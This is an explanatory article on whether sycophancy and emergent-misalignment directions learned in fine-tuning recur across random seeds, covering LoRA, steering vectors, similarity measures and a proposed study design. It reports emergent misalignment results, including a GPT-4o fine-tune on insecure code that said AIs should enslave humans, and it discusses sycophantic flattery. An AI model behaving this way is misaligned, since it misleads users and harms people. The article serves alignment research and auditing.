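# Whether behavior-specific fine-tuning directions are identifiable across random seeds

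## Fine-tuning, random seeds and directions in a model

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a new skill, style or habit. Part of the process is random. For instance, the examples are shuffled, and some of the numbers in training may start at random values. A single number, the random seed, determines these choices. Repeating a run with a different seed produces a model with different internal numbers. It is less obvious whether the two runs changed the model along the same directions or produced the same habit in different ways.

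Suppose two researchers download the same open model and the same file of conversations, in which an assistant keeps agreeing with users who are wrong. Both fine-tune the model on the file with identical settings except for the random seed, which one sets to 1 and the other to 2. Both models become sycophantic. Each researcher then computes a "sycophancy direction" from the difference between their model's internal state during flattering answers and its state during honest ones. Should the two directions match?

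There are decent reasons to expect two runs that differ only in their random seed to produce the same direction. Both start from the same weights and use the same examples, so training pushes them, on average, the same way. But a large model has far more adjustable numbers than a file of conversations can determine, and many different changes to those numbers could produce the same flattering answers. The question is whether the direction is identifiable, in the statistical sense that the model, the data and the training recipe determine it regardless of the seed.

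### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Most weights are in matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. Activations are the intermediate vectors the model computes as it processes a text, so they change with every prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which in turn changes the activations, so one can look for a "direction" in either.

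Most work on activation directions looks at the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps for each token (a word or piece of a word). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream starts as the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the input. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Since the layers communicate by adding vectors, it is natural to look for a trait as another vector in the sum.

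Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream also has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so a single coordinate has no meaning of its own. Comparing directions in two models therefore makes sense only if the models share a coordinate system. Two fine-tunes of one base model start with the same coordinate system, but there is no reason to expect two models trained from scratch to share one.

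### The weight update and LoRA

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and adjusts them step by step so that the model gives higher probability to the responses in the new data. If a weight matrix is W₀ before fine-tuning and W afterwards, the weight update is ΔW = W − W₀. In full fine-tuning, every entry of ΔW can take any value.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes W₀ and learns the update as a product of two thin matrices:

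ΔW = BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, W₀ has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A have 65,536 between them. For an input x the layer computes W₀x + BAx, so A boils the input down to r numbers and B turns those numbers into an output. (In practice the product also carries a constant factor α/r, which scales the update.)

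Hu and colleagues start A at random Gaussian values and B at zero, so their product is zero and training begins exactly at the pretrained model. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) explain in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* that if both matrices started at zero, the gradients (the slopes that training follows) would also be zero and neither matrix would change.

A little algebra makes this plain. Write G for the gradient with respect to the full matrix, and leave out the constant factor. The gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG, so each matrix needs the other to be non-zero in order to learn. With B at zero, the first step of plain gradient descent moves only B, and the update becomes

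ΔW = −ηGAᵀA

where η is the step size. Full fine-tuning would have taken the step −ηG. LoRA takes that step after passing it through AᵀA, which at this point consists entirely of numbers that the seed supplied. Since an input x meets A before anything else, the seed has a say from the very first step in what the update responds to. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the step, but the dependence on A remains.

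Random A with zero B is the default in PEFT, a software package for this kind of fine-tuning. Hayou and colleagues also study random B with zero A. In *Beyond Zero Initialization*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) start both matrices at non-zero values. BA is then random at the start, so two seeds begin from slightly different models.

### What a seed controls

Computers generate "random" numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. In a LoRA run, the seed typically determines the initial values of A and the order of the training examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), a study of models trained to reason in Greek, varies these two things and holds the corpus, the settings and the number of training steps constant. If a recipe uses dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the activations at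 each training step, the seed usually determines which ones. Some scripts also use the seed to draw the training examples from a larger pool. Changing the seed then also changes the data, so a difference between two runs could come from either.

Changing the random seed changes less in full fine-tuning than in LoRA. Every full fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained weights, so no weights are randomly initialized unless someone adds a new layer. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) added one in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, where they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters, on tasks with two possible answers. These tasks required a new output layer of 2,048 randomly initialized weights. They used one seed for that layer and another for the data order, then ran every combination, 25 by 25 on three of their four datasets, to separate the effects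 of the two. Fine-tuning a chat model on conversations keeps the old output layer, so runs with different seeds differ only in the order of the data and in any dropout.

Pretraining seeds differ from fine-tuning seeds because pretraining starts without a model, so the seed determines all of the random initial weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses one seed for the initial weights and a second for the order of the data. Two models with different pretraining seeds share neither a starting point nor a coordinate system, so evidence about them cannot settle the sycophancy example, in which both researchers downloaded the same base model.

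### A direction as a difference of means

The researchers in the example would probably compute their directions as a difference of means. The recipe is short:

1. Collect answers that show the trait and answers to the same questions that do not.
2. Run both groups through the model and record the residual stream at one layer and one token position.
3. Average each group and subtract the second average from the first.

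In a residual stream with only three numbers, two sycophantic answers might give the activations (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 2), with a mean of (4, 1, 1). Two honest answers might give (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2), with a mean of (1, 2, 1). The sycophancy direction is the difference between the means, (4, 1, 1) − (1, 2, 1) = (3, −1, 0).

The recipe leaves open which token's activations to use and how to format the prompts. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the standard version, Contrastive Activation Addition, as using activations at the last token. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses the second-to-last token and ends both members of each pair on the same answer token, so that the difference reflects behavior more than wording. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses activations at the end of the prompt and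 presents the answers as labeled A/B choices. Researchers who make different choices could extract different directions from the same model, so a fair test of the seed's effect has to hold the layer, token position and prompts fixed.

Researchers can use the direction as a steering vector by adding a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs. If h is the activation, v the direction and c the multiplier, the model continues with h + cv. A positive c should make the answers more sycophantic, and a negative c less so.

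### How to compare two directions

The usual measure for comparing two single vectors is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If seed 1 gives the direction (3, −1, 0) and seed 2 gives (2, 1, 0), the dot product is 6 − 1 = 5 and the lengths are √10 and √5. The cosine is then 5/√50, or about 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees.

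The significance of a cosine of 0.71 depends on the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, two random directions have a cosine at least that high about one time in seven. In 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically within about 0.016 of zero and would essentially never reach 0.71. Even so, two directions with a cosine of 0.71 are well short of identical. The square of 0.71 is about 0.5, so only about half of the squared length of one direction lies along the other.

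Weight updates are matrices, and comparing them requires singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece maps one input direction (the right singular vector) to one output direction (the left singular vector), with a strength given by the singular value. The leading singular vectors are those of the strongest piece.

Suppose the update from seed 1 is a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0). It maps the input (1, 0) to (3, 4) and the input (0, 1) to zero, so its input direction is (1, 0), its output direction is (0.6, 0.8) and its singular value is 5. If the update from seed 2 has rows (0, 3) and (0, 4), it has the same output direction and singular value, but its input direction is (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the first. Flattening both matrices into lists of four numbers and taking the cosine gives 0, even though the output directions are identical.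 When comparing singular vectors, only the absolute value of the cosine matters, because flipping the signs of both an input direction and its output direction leaves the matrix unchanged. When a matrix writes into the residual stream, its output direction lies in the same space as an activation direction, so researchers can compare the two.

Seeds are also harder to compare when an update has several strong components, because two seeds may divide the same content among them differently. One seed might have the output directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both sets span the same plane, but no direction from one seed has a cosine above 0.71 in absolute value with a direction from the other.

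Principal angles compare the spans. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair already found, and so on. A floor and a ramp that rises from it at 60 degrees share the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees.

Hu and colleagues summarize such a comparison with a score between 0 and 1 called the subspace overlap, which is the average of the squared cosines of the principal angles. For the floor and the ramp, it is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. This is slightly below the average of 0.667 for two random planes in three dimensions, so it is not evidence of substantial agreement. In 4,096 dimensions, two random planes would score about 0.0005 on average. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (Ban and Ji, 2025) compares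 LoRA matrices from identical and from different seeds, using a different 0-to-1 similarity score that is also derived from principal angles.

### Sycophancy and emergent misalignment

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, focus on agreement, meaning excessive affirmation of what a user believes or prefers. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines exaggerated praise separately. For example, if a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, a model that confirms this answer is agreeing sycophantically, while a model that calls the user fantastic is praising sycophantically, whether or not it accepts the wrong answer.

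Emergent misalignment is bad behavior across many topics that appears after a model is fine-tuned on bad examples from a narrow domain. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then said that AIs should enslave humans and gave harmful advice.

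Most of the evidence on fine-tuning directions concerns emergent misalignment, and applying it to sycophancy relies on analogy. Sycophantic training data contain examples of the trait itself, whereas insecure code is a much narrower behavior than the hostility that models develop after training on it. The random seed may therefore affect the outcome more in emergent misalignment than in sycophancy.

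### Why the answer matters

People who steer models would like to extract a direction once and reuse it. If the direction recurs across seeds, a vector from one run should still point the right way after a developer repeats the training with a new seed. Otherwise, each run needs its own vector, and a paper that reports "the sycophancy direction" of a fine-tuned model has described the direction for only one run.

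The problem is harder for auditors, who examine models for traits that developers may have missed or hidden. They often develop their methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. An auditor might find the sycophancy direction in a model organism and then look for it in another developer's model, without knowing the seed used to train that model. If the direction varies with the seed, the auditor could miss even strong sycophancy.

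## What it means for a direction to be identifiable

In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always imply different distributions of the observable data. Suppose we can measure only the sum of two unknown numbers, a + b, with some error. The sum is identifiable because enough measurements would reveal it, but a and b are not identifiable individually. For example, a = 1 and b = 3 imply the same distribution of measurements as a = 2 and b = 2, so no amount of extra data can distinguish these cases. Statisticians call such cases observationally equivalent.

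*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) applies this definition to steering vectors. A vector v is identifiable if no other vector gives the same outputs on every prompt and at every steering strength. The paper ignores the length of v, because doubling the vector and halving the multiplier leaves the outputs unchanged. Most definitions of identifiability ignore some differences like this. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) describes the permitted changes as an equivalence class, and notes that a smaller class generally requires stronger assumptions. A claim that a direction is identifiable should therefore specify what one can observe and which differences are ignored.

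If researchers can observe only a model's behavior, the direction for sycophancy is identifiable only if every equally sycophantic model uses the same one, regardless of its training. If they also know the base model, the data and the training recipe, the direction only has to be the same for every seed. Identifiability across seeds is this second, weaker requirement.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) defines a similar property called statistical identifiability, which holds when training a given kind of model yields the same representations up to some simple transformation. The paper distinguishes this from structural identifiability, which also depends on assumptions about the process that generated the data. Its definitions allow a margin of error ε, which suits fine-tuning because two runs with different seeds will never match exactly.

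### Repeatability is a different property

A result can recur in every run without being identifiable. Suppose gradient descent has to find two numbers that add up to 2. At each step it changes both numbers by the same amount, so a run that starts at (0, 0) always ends at (1, 1). Yet (2, 0) and (5, −3) are equally good solutions. (1, 1) recurs only because every run starts in the same place. A run that starts at (1, −1) ends at (2, 0).

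Something similar happens in LoRA. Ban and Ji fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on classification and on summarization. When both runs started with the same random A matrix, their trained A matrices were very similar despite the different tasks. When the starting values differed, the trained A matrices had little in common, even for two runs on the same task. Ban and Ji concluded that the similarity arises because A hardly moves from its random starting values during training, and not because the tasks share knowledge, as earlier work had proposed. The B matrices change much more, and they were more alike across seeds than the A matrices were.

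Repeatability can also come from the extraction method. A difference of means always yields the same vector for a given model and prompts, but Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many other vectors might steer the model just as well. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) discusses methods that break a network into component mechanisms, and describes getting the same components with different seeds as "suggestive" that they are the right ones. But the paper expresses uncertainty about whether a single correct decomposition exists, because neural networks seem to have so much degeneracy, meaning many different settings that do the same job.

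Conversely, an identifiable quantity can look unstable because each estimate of it is noisy. A coin has a definite probability of landing heads, but two people who each flip it 100 times may well count 46 heads and 55. Fine-tuning runs could scatter around a single direction in the same way. Suppose each seed gives the direction μ + ε, where μ is the seed-shared part and ε is a random error of typical length σ. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent errors are almost at right angles to one another, so the cosine between two seeds is about

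|μ|² / (|μ|² + σ²)

If the shared part μ and each seed's error are equally long, the cosine between two seeds' directions is only 0.5. But averaging 16 seeds shrinks the error to a quarter of its length, so the average has a cosine of 0.97 with μ.

Averaging across seeds helps only if the seeds share a single underlying direction. Suppose half of the seeds give one direction and the other half give another at right angles to it. With many seeds, the cosines would again average about 0.5, but each pair would have a cosine near 0 or near 1. The average direction would lie halfway between the two, and no run would have produced it. A study with only two seeds cannot distinguish this case from noise around a single direction, so it needs several.

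### Levels at which two runs can agree

Whether two runs "did the same thing" depends on where one looks. The table assumes that both runs fine-tuned the same base model.

| Level | The two runs agree if they have | Agreement here guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA factors | the same A and the same B in every adapted matrix | agreement at every other level |
| Weight update | the same ΔW in every matrix | everything except the same factors |
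| Subspace | leading singular vectors that span the same space | nothing further |
| Activation shift | the same change in activations at some layer, on every prompt | the same outputs, if all later layers also match |
| Outputs | the same next-token probabilities on every prompt | the same behavior |
| Behavior | the same rate of the trait on a test | nothing further |

Two models with the same starting weights and the same weight update ΔW are the same model. Sharing only the update's subspace guarantees much less. For example, ΔW and −ΔW span the same subspace, so their subspace overlap is 1, but if adding ΔW makes a model more sycophantic, adding −ΔW would probably make it less so.

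Two runs can also share a subspace without sharing any direction in it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found this pattern in sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into many candidate features. The unstable features from one seed rarely reappeared with another, but the low-dimensional spaces they spanned did. The features from different seeds were different mixtures of much the same content.

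Inferring weights from effects is even less reliable than inferring effects from weights. The two updates compared earlier, one with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0) and the other with rows (0, 3) and (0, 4), have a cosine of 0. But suppose the two input numbers are always equal in real text. Both updates then produce (3t, 4t) for any input (t, t), so no one could distinguish the two runs by prompting them.

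Real activations are less tidy, but *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reports a similar result. The study used LoRA to fine-tune a multimodal model to predict people's brain activity as they watched television and films. Across 15 seeds, the weight updates had an average cosine of 0.026, but the changes they made to the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93. The authors attribute the low cosine to the random A matrices. The update BA acts only on the part of an input that lies in the row space of A, which differs from seed to seed and changes little during training. Two nearly orthogonal updates can therefore compute almost the same function.

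Matching outputs do not guarantee matching activations either. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied a family of models that includes autoregressive language models. They proved that two such models can have very similar output distributions, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but dissimilar internal representations. They also observed this in image classifiers.

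*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* treats the outputs of GPT-style models as statistically identifiable and shows that, when a model's outputs are, its intermediate layers are nearly identifiable too, up to a rigid transformation such as a rotation. On its own, this helps little in comparing directions between models, since a rotation can turn any direction into any other. But two fine-tunes of the same base model start with the same coordinates, so a large rotation between them seems unlikely.

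Behavior is the weakest level of identifiability, because two models can have the same sycophancy score and quite different outputs. For example, each might accept 80% of users' false claims, with one accepting mostly claims about politics and the other mostly claims about arithmetic.

### Why LoRA factors are not comparable

A LoRA update has no unique pair of factors. For any invertible r-by-r matrix M,

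BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A)

because M and M⁻¹ cancel in the middle. Take M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), whose inverse has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The table shows one pair of factors and the pair that M turns it into, with each matrix written as its two rows.

| | Original factors | Factors after inserting M |
|---|---|---|
| B | (1, 0), (0, 2) | (1, 1), (0, 2) |
| A | (1, 1), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| BA | (1, 1), (0, 2) | (1, 1), (0, 2) |

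Given the input (1, 1), the original A produces the intermediate values (2, 1), while the new A produces (1, 1). Both versions then output (2, 2). Anyone comparing the two A matrices entry by entry, or trying to interpret their intermediate values, would find differences that have no effect on the model. The matrix M has r² entries, so at rank 8 it has 64 numbers that can vary freely without changing the update.

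Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) show in *W2T* that the ambiguity matters in practice. They trained networks to infer, from the LoRA weights of an image generator, which facial features were in the photos used for fine-tuning. Three ordinary networks that worked from the raw factors scored between 49% and 61% on a measure where guessing gives about 50%. Their own method scored 90%. It first converts each update to its singular value decomposition, which depends only on ΔW. A network that used the raw factors but was designed to account for the ambiguity did about as well, so the raw factors did contain the information that the ordinary networks failed to extract.

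Multiplying the factors together and comparing ΔW avoids this problem. The singular values and singular vectors of ΔW do not depend on M, although the vectors are unique only up to sign and only when the singular values are distinct. The spaces that the factors span are also safe to compare, because BM has the same column space as B, and M⁻¹A has the same row space as A. Ban and Ji's similarity score compares such spaces, so the dissimilar A matrices they found show that the runs responded to different inputs and cannot be explained by M.

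In a rank-1 adapter, B is a single column, A is a single row and M is a nonzero number. Inserting M can double the column and halve the row, for example, or flip the signs of both, but the adapter's input and output directions stay the same up to scale and sign. This holds for each trained adapter separately, so a new seed can still produce different directions. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, caution that an identifiable direction may not be interpretable. A single direction that has to account for the whole effect of fine-tuning is likely to mix several functions.

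### What chance agreement looks like

If two vectors point in random directions in a space with D dimensions, the average absolute value of their cosine is approximately

√(2/(πD))

*LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) uses this formula for updates to 24 matrices of 768 by 768 entries. Flattened and joined, the updates form a vector with about 14 million entries. Two random vectors of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.0002 in magnitude.

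Subspace overlap has a simpler baseline. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/d, because on average a fraction k/d of the squared length of a vector in one subspace falls inside the other. For 16 directions in a space with 896 dimensions, this is 16/896, or about 0.018. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compares the top 16 output directions in each matrix of a small Qwen model. Some of these matrices have only 128 outputs, so their baseline is 16/128, or 0.125. The average baseline over all the matrices is about 0.04.

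Beating these numbers is necessary for a claim of shared directions, but it is weak evidence for one. Watanabe and colleagues trained adapters for seven image models with the same architecture but different pretrained weights. Adapters for the same task on different models had an average absolute cosine of 0.0013, about six times the chance level. But adding the other six models' adapters to a model raised its accuracy by an average of only 0.06 percentage points, while its own adapter raised it by about 30.

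The formulas also treat all directions as equally likely, but fine-tuning might favor certain directions regardless of the data, such as those that make any chat-formatted text more probable. If updates effectively varied in only ten dimensions, two unrelated updates would have an expected absolute cosine of about 0.25, more than a thousand times the figure for 14 million dimensions.

One of Altaf's experiments shows how misleading it could be to compare overlap only with chance. He trained a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. For a control model, he swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of the training pairs, which left no consistent preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model favored the better answer 65% of the time and the control 51%. Yet the first model's update overlapped almost as much with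 the control's (0.27) as with that of a second DPO run (0.28), and both figures are about seven times the chance level. Someone who had only the two DPO runs and the random baseline might have mistaken their overlap for evidence of a "preference direction".

The comparison is imperfect because the control kept half of its pairs unchanged, and the second DPO run used a new sample of data as well as a new seed, which could have lowered its overlap. Even so, most of the agreement between the DPO runs evidently had little to do with learning the preferences.

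Altaf also found that a released version of the OLMo 2 1B model had a cosine of 0.00 with its supposed base model, so the two did not share initial weights. Their difference still looked like a real fine-tuning update when he measured how concentrated it was in a few directions. Researchers using downloaded models should therefore first check that the models share a base.

### A design that could answer the question

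To find out whether a direction belongs to a behavior, a study has to vary the seed and the behavior separately, with several seeds for each behavior and several behaviors for each seed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) does part of this, though it looks at which weights change, not the direction of the change. It varies the seed alone, then the training data alone, then the seed, data and algorithm together, and each time compares the overlap between the sets of changed weights with a random baseline.

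Suppose researchers fine-tune separate copies of a model for sycophancy, rudeness and excessive caution, and a neutral copy on ordinary answers to the same prompts. Running each of the four fine-tunes with five seeds gives 20 models and 190 pairs to compare.

| Behavior | Seed | Pairs | What could make the pair agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | 40 | The behavior and its data, or effects common to all the fine-tunes |
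| Different | Same | 30 | The same random starting values and data order, or effects common to all the fine-tunes |
| Different | Different | 120 | Effects common to all the fine-tunes |

The main result is the difference between the first row and the last. The middle row would show the kind of similarity that Ban and Ji found in the A matrices. The neutral fine-tunes help detect effects that any training would produce. For example, Masiak and colleagues describe earlier work that linked the start of emergent misalignment to a rotation of a rank-1 adapter's output direction. Other researchers later found the same rotation when they trained on harmless data.

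The training examples must stay the same when the seed changes. Ideally, each trait also has two independently written datasets, because a "sycophancy direction" found with one dataset might reflect only its topics or phrasing. The researchers should also check that every model meant to have a trait shows it, since a failed run is weak evidence of how successful runs work.

Activation directions need an upper reference point as well as a lower one. Researchers can get the upper one by splitting the test prompts in half and computing the direction from each half in the same model. If these two estimates have a cosine of only 0.9, a cosine of 0.9 between seeds is about as high as anyone could expect. Uncertainty estimates should reflect the number of runs, because the ten pairs from five seeds are not ten independent observations. Measuring many layers does not make up for having few seeds.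 Altaf notes that his confidence intervals describe the spread over layers within one run and leave out the variation between runs.

Given a particular training recipe, the results could fall into three patterns:

- **Identifiable:** Runs with the same behavior and different seeds agree almost as well as two estimates from a single model, and much better than runs with different behaviors, including the neutral ones.
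- **Partly identifiable:** Runs with the same behavior agree clearly better than the others but fall well short of the upper reference point. For instance, the cosines might be 0.5 for the same behavior, 0.1 for different behaviors and 0.95 within a single model. The direction could then have a seed-shared part and a seed-specific part, or the seeds could share a subspace or fall into a few distinct groups.
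- **Not identifiable:** Runs with the same behavior agree no better than runs with different behaviors, although all of them learned what they were supposed to. This holds even if every pair beats chance.

The result can differ between levels, so each level needs its own test. In the brain-activity study, comparing only ΔW would have suggested that the seeds had almost nothing in common. Even the first pattern would show only that the direction is identifiable given the recipe. To test whether the behavior itself requires that direction, researchers would also have to vary the recipe, for example the LoRA rank, adapter initialization and extraction method, and check whether quite different directions work equally well.

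## Whether different seeds learn the same behavior

Comparing directions across seeds makes sense only if the runs learned the same trait. In the sycophancy example, both researchers would probably test their models on conversations like those in the training file. Both models would appear sycophantic there, but they could still behave differently elsewhere. Suppose the users in the file are all wrong about arithmetic. One model might learn to agree with anything a user believes, and the other might learn to stop checking sums. The two would look identical on new arithmetic questions, but only the first would accept a user's false claims about medicine. If their activation directions differed, the simplest explanation would be that the models had learned different behaviors.

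### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Such models can behave very differently on other data, and arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which one the pipeline returns.

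One of their illustrations is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns: the rate β at which an infected person infects others, and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so we can estimate only that difference from early case counts. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But infections peak at about 23% of the population with the first pair of values and about 40% with the second.

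This resembles the earlier example in which only the sum a + b is identifiable, except that later data would show which version is right. A suitable test, which D'Amour and colleagues call a stress test, can detect the differences between underspecified models.

### Early evidence from BERT and image classifiers

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) is the best-known demonstration in language models. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset that tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs used the same pretrained weights, data and settings, and differed only in the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the examples.

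The models performed similarly on new MNLI examples. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. For example, "the judge thanked the baker" does not imply that the baker thanked the judge, but a model that relies only on shared words will label it as an implication. On pairs like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

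Scores on some HANS categories varied little across seeds. On passive sentences, every model scored between 0% and 4%, a flaw that different training data might have prevented but a different seed would not. McCoy and colleagues suggest that scores varied on other categories because training can reach many equally good solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence that models that handled word overlap well lie in separate low-loss regions from those that did not.

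D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in several other settings. They pretrained BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each model with 20 more. On a sentence-similarity task, they measured how closely each model's associations between gender and occupation followed US employment statistics. They also trained one image classifier from scratch 50 times and fine-tuned a larger one 30 times from a single checkpoint.

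| Models | What varied | Spread on data like the training data | Spread on a stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 BERT fine-tunes (McCoy and colleagues) | Output layer and data order | Accuracy from 83.6% to 84.8% | Accuracy from 0% to 66% on swapped subject and object |
| 100 BERT fine-tunes (D'Amour and colleagues) | Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Correlation with human ratings from 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with employment statistics from 0.3 to 0.7 |
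| 50 image classifiers trained from scratch | Training seed | Standard deviation of 0.1 points | Standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated images |
| 30 image classifiers fine-tuned from one checkpoint | Fine-tuning seed and type of initialization | Standard deviation of 0.1 points | Standard deviation of 1.9 points on images with altered contrast |

Some variation between runs is noise from a limited test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times and split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, so their higher scores were almost entirely luck. But Jordan found real differences between runs when the test data came from a different distribution from the training data, and when fine-tuning was unstable, as it was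 for the large version of BERT.

D'Amour and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing the variation in scores with what they would expect if errors fell at random among the models. The variation was about that large on ordinary test images, but clearly larger on photos of familiar objects in unusual settings.

Scores can vary across seeds even on data like the training data. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points (a variance of 12.8) across five fine-tuning seeds.

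These language results all come from tasks in which the model outputs a label or a score. The BERT models also had a new, randomly initialized output layer, unlike a chat model fine-tuned on conversations. So although the results show that seeds can change how a model generalizes, they are a poor guide to how often this happens in chat models.

### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested for emergent misalignment in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 5,400 coding examples, once with insecure answers and once with secure ones, and repeated both runs with a second seed. The seed presumably changed the adapters' starting values and the order of the examples.

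Each fine-tuned model then completed 240 unfinished sentences on topics such as deception, violence and shutdown, three times per sentence. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). Schreiber and Goldstein measured emergent misalignment as the secure-code model's average score minus the insecure-code model's, which excludes any harm that comes from fine-tuning on code in general.

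Two models had a significant effect on both seeds, and three on only one:

| Model | Parameters | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
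| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |

The other seven models showed no emergent misalignment, although one of them has a result for only one seed.

The results for the three models in the lower rows do not establish that the seed determined whether misalignment emerged, even though each model had a significant result on only one seed. If every seed of a model had the same true effect and the test detected it half the time, half of such models would still show a significant effect on exactly one of two seeds.

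The reported p-values allow a rough check of whether chance could explain the gaps between seeds. For Llama-3.1-70B, an effect of 0.99 with a p-value of 0.051 implies a standard error of about 0.5. If the estimate for the other seed is about as precise, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed 1.07 about one time in seven. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one about half the time. Qwen3-30B-Base has the strongest evidence of a real difference between seeds, but that evidence is borderline.

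Missing data may explain some of the imprecision. Scores between 0 and 10 have a standard deviation of at most 5, so with 720 completions from each model, the standard error of the difference between two mean scores would be at most about 0.26. The p-values for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base imply standard errors of about 1, so those comparisons must have used far fewer completions, probably because Schreiber and Goldstein excluded completions that the judge classified as code.

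An effect can be significant on both seeds and still differ in size between them. DeepSeek-V3.1, which the study classes as consistent, has the largest gap between seeds in the table, at 1.36 points. Because each effect compares two fine-tuned models, the gap could come from a change in the secure-code model rather than the insecure-code one.

Timing offers another explanation for the one-seed results. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints throughout training, which lasted about 40 steps. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the last checkpoint without a significant effect was at step 8 on both seeds. In the three one-seed models, it was at step 28, 32 or 36 in the run that became misaligned. These runs had barely started to show the behavior when training stopped, so a slightly slower run would not have shown a significant effect. The pace seems to vary with the seed. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint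 without a significant effect was at step 24 on one seed and step 12 on the other. Two runs stopped at the same step could therefore be at different stages of learning the same behavior.

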